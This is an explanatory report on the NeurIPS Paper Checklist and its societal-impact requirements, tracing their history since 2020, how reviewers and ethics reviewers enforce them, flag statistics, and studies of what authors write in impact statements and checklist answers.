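# The NeurIPS Paper Checklist and Societal-Impact Requirements

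## What the checklist asks and how it developed

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. Every submission must include the NeurIPS Paper Checklist, a list of questions answered yes, no or n/a. Most concern scientific rigour, such as whether other researchers could repeat an experiment. A few concern the work's effects on society, and one of these, the safeguards item, covers the release of models or data that carry a high risk of misuse. In 2021 the checklist replaced the broader impact statement, a section on positive and negative societal consequences that NeurIPS had required in every 2020 submission.

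Authors upload an anonymous PDF with at most nine pages of main text to OpenReview, a website for managing peer review. If the paper breaks a submission rule, NeurIPS may reject it without full review (desk rejection). Otherwise, technical reviewers judge its scientific merit, the authors respond, and the reviewers discuss the paper with an area chair, who oversees them and recommends acceptance or rejection. Area chairs and senior area chairs make the initial decisions together, according to the main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026). The program chairs run the whole process and have the final say. Reviewers and area chairs can also flag a paper for ethics review, a second, advisory review by people with expertise in ethics.

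### The reproducibility checklist and the broader impact statement

The first NeurIPS checklist covered reproducibility, not societal impact. It was part of a program the conference started in 2019 to make published results easier to verify. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau and Vincent-Lamarre, 2020) describes the program's three components: a policy on submitting code, a community-wide challenge to reproduce results, and a Machine Learning Reproducibility checklist that formed part of the submission process.

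NeurIPS added societal impact to its rules a year later. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include a statement of the potential broader impact of their work, covering "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the limit of eight content pages. The organisers also reserved the right to reject a submission on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality, for example if its primary purpose was harm or injury.

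Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, said that norms for the statements were "not yet well established" and would probably form over the next several conferences, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). He also said that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, to keep the review anonymous, though the 2021 program chairs later described them as part of submissions. Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto complained that the policy would "lead to trivialization of important issues". Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute in New York, called it a step in the right direction, but said that researchers' education had not given them a vocabulary for such questions.

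### The move to a checklist in 2021

The broader impact statement lasted one year as a stand-alone requirement. In the blog post *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021), the 2021 program chairs explained why they replaced it. They had read the feedback from the 2020 author survey, listened to a workshop on broader impacts at the 2020 conference and looked at similar efforts in other communities. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on how to do research responsibly and more flexibility in how to write about it.

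The chairs also wanted a single list to cover reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact, and they wanted authors to think about these matters early. They therefore put the questions in the LaTeX template, the file in which authors write the paper. The questions drew on the reproducibility checklist, documentation formats for datasets and models, and guidelines from other conferences. Volunteers tried them out on their own papers before the launch.

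Most of the questions were about disclosure. For instance, authors had to state whether they had included their code, but they did not have to release it. The chairs said "yes" was generally preferable to "no", but they expected some authors to answer "no" and said that doing so would not be grounds for rejection. Reviewers were to reward authors for being candid about limitations and negative impacts.

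The change to the page limit probably mattered as much as the questions did. In 2020, authors had to discuss impacts in a separate section that did not count toward the eight-page limit. From 2021, they could put the discussion wherever it fitted best, but it counted toward the limit, which the chairs raised to nine pages. The chairs encouraged authors to give priority to societal impacts in the extra page but did not reserve any of it for that discussion. A paper with half a page on impacts therefore still had more room for technical content than in 2020, but leaving out the discussion would have freed another half page.

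That arrangement still holds, with some flexibility. Under NeurIPS's 2026 handbook, authors need no section titled "broader impacts" and may place the discussion anywhere, including the supplemental material "if appropriate", as long as it does not take the paper over the page limit. Appendices do not count towards that limit, so authors can save space by moving the discussion there, though reviewers do not have to read supplemental material.

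### The Code of Ethics

As of 2020, NeurIPS had published no standard for ethical conduct. The board then gave the general chair a mandate to form a committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethics specialists and legal scholars. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes the guidelines the committee developed from notes that the 2020 ethics reviewers had used. One part covered the potential negative impacts of research, and another covered good research practice, especially with data about people. The 2021 checklist included a question on whether authors had read the guidelines and made sure that their paper conformed.

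These guidelines grew into the Code of Ethics, which now sets the ethical standards for submissions. NeurIPS released a first draft as a provisional code in 2022 (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*) and adopted the code in April 2023. *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023) presented it as an initial version and the result of a multi-year effort. All eight people who had signed the 2021 post worked on the code. The announcement also distinguished it from the older Code of Conduct, which deals with professional behaviour, including plagiarism and fraud.

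The NeurIPS code of ethics covers harms that arise in the course of research (underpaid crowdworkers, data collected without consent), harms that may follow from the results, and ways to reduce both. Much of it lists things that researchers "should consider", but it also contains a few flat prohibitions. NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons systems more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity.

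### From 18 questions to 16 items

The original template, NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021), has 18 questions in five groups. The first group is for all authors, and the others are for papers with theory, experiments, existing or new assets such as code and datasets, or human subjects. The current version, part of the style file that NeurIPS (2026) issues to authors, has fewer questions, but each comes with up to a page of guidelines, and the rules for answering are stricter.

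| Subject | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Societal impact | Negative impacts only | Positive and negative impacts |
| Ethical standard | Authors have read the guidelines and the paper conforms | The research conforms "in every respect" to the Code of Ethics |
| Safeguards for risky releases | No question | Item 11 |
| Personal or offensive content in data | A question of its own | No separate question; the Code of Ethics covers personal data |
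| Pay of participants | Hourly wage and total amount | Details of compensation, if any |
| Use of large language models | No question | Item 16 |
| Justification of answers | Optional | One or two sentences, even for n/a |
| Checklist in the accepted paper | Encouraged | Required |

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2023) required authors to fill in the checklist as a form on OpenReview. NeurIPS (2023) confirmed in its advice to authors that the PDFs had no checklist and that accepted papers did not need one. Unlike in later years, readers therefore cannot find the answers in the 2023 papers. In 2024 the checklist returned to the PDF, and NeurIPS warned that it would desk-reject papers without it.

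The safeguards item is absent from the 2021 template and is item 11 of 15 in NeurIPS's 2024 template. Circumstantial evidence suggests that it was most likely added in 2023. The checklist guidelines on NeurIPS's website in April 2026 still contained what look like remnants of a web form. Their paragraph on safeguards includes the instruction "Enter yes, no, n/a, or an explanation if appropriate", which would make little sense in a LaTeX file. The Code of Ethics also dates from the spring of 2023, and its clause on responsible release shares most of a sentence with the guidelines for the safeguards item.

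The 2023 call for papers required authors to describe any large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots) that was important to their methodology, and held them responsible for every word and figure. The 2024 checklist template had no question about LLMs. A declaration on LLM use first appears as item 16 in the template from NeurIPS (2025), and it remains there in 2026. It applies only where an LLM is an important, original or non-standard part of the core method, so authors who used one only to polish their prose have nothing to declare.

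### Answering the checklist in 2026

Under the 2026 rules, NeurIPS desk-rejects papers that omit the checklist. Answering "no" generally does not lead to rejection if the authors justify it properly. NeurIPS accepts, for example, that error bars would have taken too much computation or that the authors could not find a dataset's licence. Authors who answer "yes" must point to the section of the paper that supports the answer. "N/a" can mean that the question does not apply or that the information is not available, and it too needs a sentence or two of justification. Authors may not alter the questions.

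NeurIPS tolerates "no" as an answer, but it warns authors that a "no" on the claims or reproducibility items "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". Reviewers use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, and area chairs and ethics reviewers can also see it. After acceptance, authors may revise their answers, and NeurIPS publishes the final version with the paper.

Thirteen of the 16 items deal with matters other than limitations, broader impacts and safeguards:

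- Item 1 is about whether the abstract and introduction match what the paper delivers.
- Item 3 covers theory: full assumptions and complete, correct proofs.
- Items 4 to 8 cover experiments, from reproducibility and access to code and data through training details and error bars to computing resources.
- Item 9 is the declaration that the research conforms to the Code of Ethics. Here "n/a" means that the authors have not reviewed the code.
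- Items 12 and 13 concern the licences of existing assets and the documentation of new ones.
- Items 14 and 15 concern people who take part in research: their instructions and pay, the risks to them, and approval by an institutional review board or its equivalent.
- Item 16 is the declaration of LLM use.

### Limitations

Under item 2, authors state whether the paper discusses the limitations of the work. "No" means that the work has limitations the paper does not discuss. "N/a" means that the work has no limitations, a claim few authors could credibly make about an empirical paper. In practice this leaves "yes" as the only comfortable answer, and the guidelines mostly describe what a good discussion would contain.

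Under the guidelines, authors should name any strong assumptions and consider what happens when these fail. They should say if they tested a method on only a few datasets or with a few runs, and describe the conditions that affect its performance. For example, a facial recognition algorithm may do poorly in low light. The guidelines also cover computational efficiency and, where relevant, problems of privacy and fairness.

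NeurIPS recognises that authors may worry that reviewers will use an honest list of weaknesses as grounds for rejection. It responds that it may be worse for authors if reviewers find an unacknowledged limitation themselves, and it promises to instruct reviewers specifically not to penalise honesty about limitations.

### Broader impacts and the exemption for foundational work

Item 10 developed from the 2020 statement. Authors state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. "N/a" means the work has no societal impact. Authors who answer "n/a" or "no" should explain why the work has no impact or why the paper does not address it.

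The guidelines' examples of negative impact include malicious or unintended uses, such as disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance, and problems of fairness, privacy and security. Under the guidelines, authors should consider harm that could arise when people use the technology as intended and it works, when they use it as intended and it gives wrong results, and when they misuse it. The first case is easy to overlook, but a surveillance system, for example, can do harm because it works well.

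Authors "could also discuss" possible mitigation strategies, but this is optional. The suggestions include gated release (limiting who can obtain a model), publishing defences alongside attacks, and mechanisms for monitoring misuse or tracking how a system learns from feedback over time. They also include improving the efficiency and accessibility of machine learning, although it is less clear how that would reduce misuse.

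NeurIPS expects many papers to be foundational research with no particular application, so under its guidelines, authors need to point out a negative application only if there is a direct path to it. For example, authors who improve the quality of generative models may legitimately point out that people could use them to make deepfakes for disinformation. Authors who propose a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not point out that it could help people train deepfake models faster.

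A better generative model and a better optimiser both help someone who wants to make deepfakes. The model directly improves the fakes, whereas the optimiser speeds up training of every kind, and deepfakes are one use among very many. The exemption therefore depends on how directly the work is linked to a harm, not on the size of its eventual effect, even though a much faster optimiser could easily change more in the world than a slightly better image generator. This is still understandable, because the inventor of an optimiser has little to say about deepfakes that would not apply to every other optimiser. Cases in between are harder. For example, a method that makes it cheaper to adapt language models to new tasks has no single application, but it is closer to particular misuses than an optimiser is, so its authors have to judge for themselves which example it resembles.

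The answer options fit this exemption poorly. A researcher submitting a generic optimiser would naturally choose "n/a", but for this item "n/a" means that the work has no societal impact, which is a much stronger claim than that it has no direct path to a harmful use. "No", with a sentence explaining that the work is foundational, would be more accurate.

### Safeguards

Item 11 is narrower, requiring authors to state whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". NeurIPS does not define high risk, but its examples are pre-trained language models, image generators and scraped datasets, which cover much of what machine learning researchers release. "N/a" means that the paper poses no such risks. The guidelines don't define "yes" and "no" for this item, so the general rules apply. Authors who answer "yes" should point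 to the section that describes the safeguards, and those who answer "no" must give a reason.

For models, authors might allow "controlled use" by requiring users to follow usage guidelines, restricting access to the model, or adding safety filters. Any of these measures could support a "yes", though usage guidelines are weaker than restricted access because they depend on the user's good faith. For datasets scraped from the internet, authors should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images. NeurIPS acknowledges that providing effective safeguards is difficult and that many papers do not need them, but it encourages authors to "make a best faith effort".

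The item applies to what authors release, but a paper can be risky without releasing a model or a dataset. Authors who release neither but describe a new attack on a deployed system could reasonably answer "n/a" here, and the danger would then come up only under broader impacts. Under the Code of Ethics, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the responsible disclosure procedures of the system's owners. The checklist has no separate item for this duty, so authors affirm it only through item 9, where they make a general declaration that their research conforms to the code.

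## How reviewers enforce the requirements, and what conference records show

Once a paper includes the checklist, NeurIPS leaves reviewers to judge the quality of the answers. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS invites technical reviewers to use the checklist when they prepare a review. They don't have to, so a reviewer could complete the review form without reading any of the answers.

### The 2026 review form

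The review form has no field for the checklist or for broader impacts. The closest is "Limitations", where reviewers judge whether the authors have adequately addressed "the limitations and implications of their work". They enter "yes" if so and suggest improvements if not. The 2021 field was more explicit. It was called "Limitations And Societal Impact", and reviewers had to judge how well the authors had dealt with potential negative impacts. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 form.

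Ethics also affects the overall score, which runs from 1 to 6. A paper that earns a 5 or 6 should have "no unaddressed ethical considerations". The descriptions of scores 1 and 2 include unaddressed or incompletely addressed ethical considerations as example reasons to reject. The descriptions of the borderline scores, 3 and 4, do not mention ethics. A reviewer who took the scale literally could therefore give the lowest score to a technically excellent paper. NeurIPS does not specify whether a missing discussion of societal impact counts as an unaddressed ethical consideration.

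Reviewers can raise an ethics flag in a separate field. They tick a box for no or very minor concerns, a clear major concern, or one or more of eight areas where they want an expert's opinion. The areas include safety and security, deception and harassment, and human rights. A flag means that the paper has potential problems that would justify rejection if an expert confirmed them. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to lower their score as well before the ethics review.

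If the problem is clear, reviewers do not need an ethics review and should take the matter to the area chair. The handbook gives two examples in a note under the form. One is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which the Code of Ethics rules out. The other is a paper "that fails to discuss dual-use implications for their method", meaning that the authors ignore harmful uses of a method that also has beneficial ones. In the second case, reviewers can either ask the authors to revise the final version or favour rejection and encourage them to submit to another conference, as they would with any other fixable flaw.

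This instruction is the closest the handbook comes to a penalty for ignoring misuse, but it fits poorly with the checklist. Authors may answer "no" on broader impacts if they give a reason, and they need not point out remote applications of foundational work. NeurIPS gives reviewers no criteria for choosing between revision and rejection, so two papers with the same omission could easily get different decisions.

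### The ethics review

In 2026 the main ethics review period ran from July 6 to July 20, ending two days before authors received their reviews. An emergency period for late requests followed. Each ethics reviewer handles up to five papers. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, reviewers treat a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, which they must "validate or disprove". They can also suggest ways to reduce a risk, though authors do not have to eliminate it.

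Authors can respond to an ethics review, and the technical reviewers and area chair take it into account. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the program chairs can do so on ethical grounds. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) instead reserved such decisions for area chairs. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes these rejections as rare and the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and it publishes an ethics review only if an accepted paper's authors choose to release it.

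### Flags and outcomes since 2020

NeurIPS has published information about ethics review for every year from 2020 to 2025, but the level of detail varies greatly. The figures for 2020, 2021 and 2025 submissions cover only the main track, while those for 2022 to 2024 also include the datasets and benchmarks track, which began in 2021.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged papers | Flag rate | Ethics reviewers | Reported outcomes |
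|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | Not reported (13 reviewed) | – | 22 | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 | 1 rejected, 8 conditionally accepted |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 500 or 474 | 4.6% or 4.4% | 128 | Partial, datasets track only |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 | None |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 | None |
| 2025 | 21,575 | Not reported | – | 641 | None |

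In 2020, ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. Thirteen papers met both conditions. NeurIPS rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as removing problematic datasets or thoroughly revising the broader impact statement. These figures come from the program chairs' report, as quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), and the quoted passage does not include the outcome for the remaining two papers.

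In 2021 NeurIPS sent every flagged paper to ethics review, even those unlikely to be accepted on technical grounds, so that all authors could benefit from the feedback. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of flagged papers as 265 in one place and 264 in another. Eight papers received conditional acceptance, and all were eventually accepted. The program chairs rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline.

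NeurIPS rejected four of 13 papers after ethics review in 2020 and one of 265 in 2021. These rates are not comparable, because the 2020 group excluded papers that were already heading for rejection. The absolute numbers are a better guide to whether NeurIPS became more lenient. Ethics review led to rejection or conditional acceptance for 11 papers in 2020 and nine in 2021, out of a similar number of submissions. Outright rejections fell from four to one, but these numbers are too small to establish a trend.

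In 2021, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. A flag may have hurt a paper's chances, but Bengio and colleagues also found that some reviewers had flagged papers they didn't like, for example because the results were poorly presented. Part of the gap could therefore reflect weak papers attracting flags.

The 2022 ethics review records give conflicting counts of flagged papers. Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the review that year, counted 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track. In its reflections on the 2023 process, NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112. The totals also differ (500 and 474), so moving papers between tracks cannot explain the difference. The later post describes its statistics as preliminary and does not mention the earlier figures.

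The same post appears to contain an arithmetical error. Its 2023 percentages for each area of concern match the counts only if the denominator is 362, the number of main-track papers flagged in 2022, instead of 395, the number flagged in 2023. For instance, reviewers flagged 122 papers for discrimination, bias or fairness, which is 30.9% of 395, but the post gives 33.7%. At 30.9%, the rate was 2.4 times the 2022 rate of 13.0%, but the post describes it as nearly triple.

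Even the corrected increase probably overstates any change in reviewers' concerns. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area or by ticking "I don't know", but neither option was available in 2023. Reviewers named 295 areas for 362 papers in 2022 and 588 areas for 395 papers in 2023, so most categories would have grown even if the papers had been equally problematic.

The NeurIPS (2024) fact sheet gives the number of flagged papers, 958, but not their outcomes. The NeurIPS (2025) fact sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers but not how many papers they handled. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) does not cover ethics review, although it reports 11 cases in which a decision was overturned because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. The flag rate has roughly doubled since 2021, but nobody outside the conference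 can tell whether rejections on ethical grounds have also increased.

### Checklist answers and decisions

None of these reports compares authors' checklist answers with whether their papers were accepted. Researchers would find it hard to make that comparison themselves, because NeurIPS publishes the checklists of accepted papers but releases a rejected paper only if its authors opt in within two weeks of the decision. Those who opt in are unlikely to be typical.

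The one direct observation of how useful the checklist was to reviewers is unfavourable. Ethics reviewers in 2021 were not required to read papers in full, but according to Bengio and colleagues, the checklist's pointers did not give reviewers enough to judge whether authors had reflected properly on ethical issues, so in practice they had to read the whole paper.

The published counts do not separate misuse from other concerns. In 2023, reviewers flagged 76 main-track papers for "inappropriate potential applications and impact", but that category also covered human rights concerns. They flagged 91 for privacy and security, a category that included consent problems. It is unknown how often the safeguards item led anyone to object to a release.

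### The consistency experiment

In 2021 the program chairs also tested how much decisions depended on who reviewed a paper. They duplicated a random 10% of submissions and gave the two copies to separate committees, which did not know about the experiment. When authors received their first reviews, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration. Reviewers had flagged 23 papers in one set of copies and 22 in the other, but only three papers were flagged in both.

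If reviewers had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was three papers, and an overlap at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The flags were therefore not purely random, but they were close to random from an author's point of view, because a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other.

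Decisions to accept or reject papers were more consistent than ethics flags. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers (23%), and each would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. But they accepted more than a fifth of the papers and flagged fewer than 3%, and it is harder to agree on rare choices. The selection of papers for talks and other special recognition is a fairer comparison. The committees chose 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three, compared with 0.8 expected by chance. By this measure, reviewers were about as inconsistent in flagging ethical problems as committees were in choosing the best papers, though the comparison is rough because only three papers overlapped in each case.

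Much of the inconsistency arises because a single reviewer can flag a paper. At the 2021 conference, eight papers received flags from more than one reviewer, while the other 97% of flagged papers were each flagged by only one.

### False alarms and missed papers

Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often than the people who raised the flags did. In 2021, 202 papers received two ethics reviews. The percentages in the retrospective imply that both reviewers saw an ethical issue in about 39% of these papers and neither did in about 35%. They disagreed on the remaining 26%, about half as often as they would have if each had answered independently. For roughly a third of the papers, one reviewer thought the authors had failed to acknowledge the problem and the other thought they had acknowledged it adequately.

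So at least a third of the flags on these papers were false alarms, according to both experts. Some concerned plagiarism, which NeurIPS had mistakenly listed on the form even though it was outside the scope of ethics review. In 2022 the ethics chairs examined 115 main-track papers that reviewers had flagged without choosing a category and found no apparent issue in 103. Those 103 made up a quarter of all flagged papers in the track, not counting false alarms among papers flagged with a category.

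The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs major conferences on language processing, screens flagged papers before sending them to full ethics review. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), its ethics chairs examined 391 flagged papers and identified 75 as needing a full review. In the 56 cases with a reported decision, reviewers found issues in all but one and recommended rejecting four papers. NeurIPS could probably reduce its ethics reviewers' workload in the same way, although screening would not catch problems in papers that nobody had flagged.

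Late in the 2021 review process, the program chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged but had not. Some used datasets whose creators had withdrawn them for ethical reasons, and others generated faces or voices or dealt with surveillance. The ethics chairs ran similar searches in 2022, but the organisers did not publish how many papers the searches found in either year. Keyword searches can find only known problems, so they would miss a paper with a novel route to misuse.

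### Education or enforcement

Lance Fortnow, the theoretical computer scientist who wrote the Computational Complexity post, could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used to reject the four papers in 2020. He accepted that there might be legitimate reasons, such as a breach of professional ethics, but saw a fine line between rejecting papers for such reasons and rejecting them because one dislikes their questions or results. The 2021 data show that whether a paper reached the ethics reviewers was largely a matter of luck, which makes the charge of arbitrariness harder to dismiss.

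Bengio and colleagues, the 2021 chairs, write that ethics reviews at this early stage are "educational, not prohibitive" and are meant to prompt reflection, not to police submissions. On this view, inconsistent flagging does limited harm, because a mistaken flag leads to an extra review that authors can rebut, and a missed flag means they go without some advice.

This is a good defence of most ethics reviews, which ended with a suggestion to discuss an issue more fully. It is weaker for the few papers that NeurIPS rejected or accepted conditionally, because their authors faced consequences that others with similar papers may have avoided. The defence is also weaker under the 2026 form, because reviewers now use a flag to mark a possible reason for rejection.

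In 2021, authors responded to 31% of the ethics reviews, and Bengio and colleagues report that some made significant improvements. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, looked for lasting effects at another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes all its submissions. Among papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics concerns and that were rejected or withdrawn, they traced 446 to later public versions. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing related to the concern, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing identifiers or restricting access to data.

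The result is discouraging, but the 83% who changed no methods did not all ignore good advice. If false alarms are as common at ICLR as they were at NeurIPS in 2021, many of these authors had nothing to fix. Others may have needed only a better discussion of risks. The study also leaves out accepted papers, over which a conference has the most leverage, and projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Still, it suggests that authors seldom redo their work once the reviewers who objected no longer have influence over it. The study recommends that conferences require researchers to disclose earlier ethics flags confidentially when they resubmit a paper.

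### The datasets track and its metadata rule

Reviewers flag a larger share of papers in the datasets track, where questions of consent and privacy are common, than in the main track (11.0% compared with 3.2% in 2023). In 2022, ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31 of the 81 flagged datasets papers. They rated 25 of these as serious, and in another four cases the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance. The track's own chairs made the final decisions, which Luccioni and colleagues do not report.

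The 2023 chairs reported that flags in this track fell from 112 in 2022 to 107 in 2023, even though submissions more than doubled. If the 2022 chairs' own count of 81 is correct, the number rose. The rate fell on either count, from 25% or 18% to 11%. The 2023 chairs were "heartened" by the drop they reported and took it as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but reviewers may also have become more sparing with flags.

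The track now relies on documentation as well as flags. In 2025 NeurIPS required authors to describe new datasets in Croissant, a machine-readable format. An optional responsible-AI extension covered matters such as biases and sensitive content, but few submissions used it, according to NeurIPS's report on the 2025 track. In 2026 NeurIPS made the extension compulsory, and its reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) require a minimum of responsible-AI metadata, including known biases, personal or sensitive information, intended uses and social impact. Reviewers receive an automated report on whether these fields are present, and NeurIPS may desk-reject a paper that leaves them empty or fills them with placeholder text.

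The new rule is easier to enforce consistently than the ethics flag because software can detect an empty field in every submission. Software cannot establish that a description of biases is honest or complete, so NeurIPS instructs reviewers to judge the content. In a survey of 155 reviewers after the 2025 conference, 69% found the automated reports useful or very useful, but 11% had based their evaluations on the papers alone, without inspecting the datasets directly.

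## What authors write and how they regard the requirement

Researchers have studied the 2020 broader impact statements far more closely than the checklist answers that replaced them, so the best evidence concerns a rule no longer in force. The statements were easy to collect because nearly every accepted paper had one under a similar heading. Later discussions of societal impact are harder to find because they can appear anywhere in a paper.

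### The 2020 statements

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, extracted the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. NeurIPS had allowed very theoretical papers to say that a statement was not applicable, so the researchers counted how many papers opted out with this or something similar. They treated anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements by hand. They counted 185 opt-outs (10% of papers). They found 74 of the short statements ambiguous, but counting all or none of these as opt-outs would have kept the share between 7% and 11%.

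Opt-outs were common in theory (25%) and optimisation (24%) papers but rare in applied work (2%). So three-quarters of theory papers included a statement that their authors could probably have skipped.

Most statements were short, with a median of 138 words and a mean of 169, about one paragraph. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Statements in language processing papers averaged 223 words even without GPT-3, compared with 166 in computer vision papers, although vision research has some of the most obvious potential misuses, such as surveillance and deepfakes.

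Ashurst and colleagues compared positive and negative content by counting synonyms. The average statement had 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". They call this a crude proxy, because it misses cases where an author mentions a use in healthcare without calling it a benefit. It would also miss a harm described in neutral language, so the counts are weak evidence that the statements lean slightly positive.

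In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted passages from 300 randomly chosen statements into themes. One researcher did the coding, and the other two checked the themes in regular meetings. They stopped when further statements added little new. They do not report testing whether a second person coding independently would have reached the same counts.

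| Theme | Share of 300 statements | Mostly technical or societal |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% | Technical |
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Both |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% | Technical |
| Privacy | 19% | Societal |
| Generalisability | 15% | Technical |
| Accuracy | 13% | Technical |
| Environment | 10% | Societal |
| Labour | 6% | Societal |
| Media and misinformation | 6% | Societal |

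The most common theme was efficiency, which is primarily a technical benefit. Some authors linked it to lower energy use or cheaper access, but others presented a faster method as good in itself and did not discuss its effects on society. Even a long, sincere statement could therefore omit the societal impact that NeurIPS had asked about.

Some statements described only benefits. Others discussed benefits at length and ended with a brief caveat, as in a reinforcement learning paper whose authors noted that any such method could have military uses and added, "Our work is no exception." Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count either pattern, so their study cannot show what share of authors avoided discussing negative impacts.

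Specificity varied just as much. A few authors worked through a detailed case, such as the use of their method in parole decisions, while others only named a field. In about 64% of statements, authors mentioned who might be affected, though often just as "healthcare" or the research community, and in 10% they mentioned when. To reduce harm, authors gave advice on safe or effective use in about 21% of statements, such as checking a model's assumptions or developing ways to detect deepfakes, and on protecting privacy in 5%.

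### What changed in 2021

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) studied how authors responded to a checklist that asked only about negative impacts. For *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, they searched the 2021 papers and their PDF supplements for five phrases, including "broader impact" and "societal impact", and found a discussion of impacts in 768 papers (32.9%). Discussions in the main text had a median length of 113 words, somewhat shorter than in 2020.

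A phrase search can miss discussions that use different wording. The researchers read a dozen of the 1,566 papers that the search did not match and found no discussion of impacts, but the sample was very small. If a fifth of those 1,566 papers had discussed impacts, a sample of that size would still include none of them about 7% of the time. The true share would then be 46%, still far below the 90% of 2020, so the share did fall, though by an uncertain amount. The new page limit may explain part of the fall.

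Liu and colleagues then coded a random 30% of the discussions, 231 in all. Authors wrote about malicious users in 33 (14%) and about use outside the settings they had designed the method for in 41 (18%). The same few harms recurred, mainly deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, though one paper mentioned biochemical weapons. Authors proposed a way to reduce harm in only 26 discussions (11%), and in five (2.2%) they had put one into practice.

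Authors often passed responsibility to someone else. Some told practitioners to take "care" without explaining what that involved. Others said that their paper shared the problems of its whole subfield and added no new ones, or left the matter to future work. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a denial of agency. That seems fair where authors released a usable system, but the inventor of a clustering method has little control over who uses it and for what.

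They also treat the 84 discussions (36%) that mentioned positive impacts as playing down the negative ones. This is less convincing, because the vast majority of those discussions also covered harms, and NeurIPS now asks authors to discuss both.

### Studies of checklist answers

There seems to be no large study of how NeurIPS authors answer the items on broader impacts or safeguards, even though the checklists of accepted papers are public. The closest substitute is *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), which analysed all 73,922 answers in the published checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a major conference on language processing. The conference's 23-question checklist drew partly on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. In the main track, 44.9% of the justifications for "no" were poor, meaning very brief or empty. About 6% of checklists contained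 logical contradictions, such as "no" to a general question and "yes" to one that depended on it. Jinnath and Zhao judged that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work.

Of these figures, the one for contradictions is the most informative, because contradictions show carelessness whatever the paper's topic. Dismissals of risk are harder to judge, since some papers on language processing pose very little risk. The results may not apply to NeurIPS, where authors must justify every answer, including "n/a".

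Jinnath and Zhao also describe earlier work by Magnusson and colleagues (2023), who examined 10,405 anonymous submissions to language-processing conferences. Papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates, and some authors gave the same answer to every checklist item. The higher acceptance rates may be because better papers earn more "yes" answers, but an author who noticed the pattern would have a reason to tick "yes" whenever possible.

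Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology examine NeurIPS papers directly. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Classify Scientific Papers* (Wielinga, 2026), five people annotated about 80 papers from 2024 against the checklist. Broader impacts was among the items they agreed on least. A language model given the same task matched the human answers on that item only about 65% of the time. The mismatches often arose because the model answered "no" when a paper had no section with that title, while the annotators had found discussions spread through the text. This is another reason to suspect that automated searches undercount such discussions.

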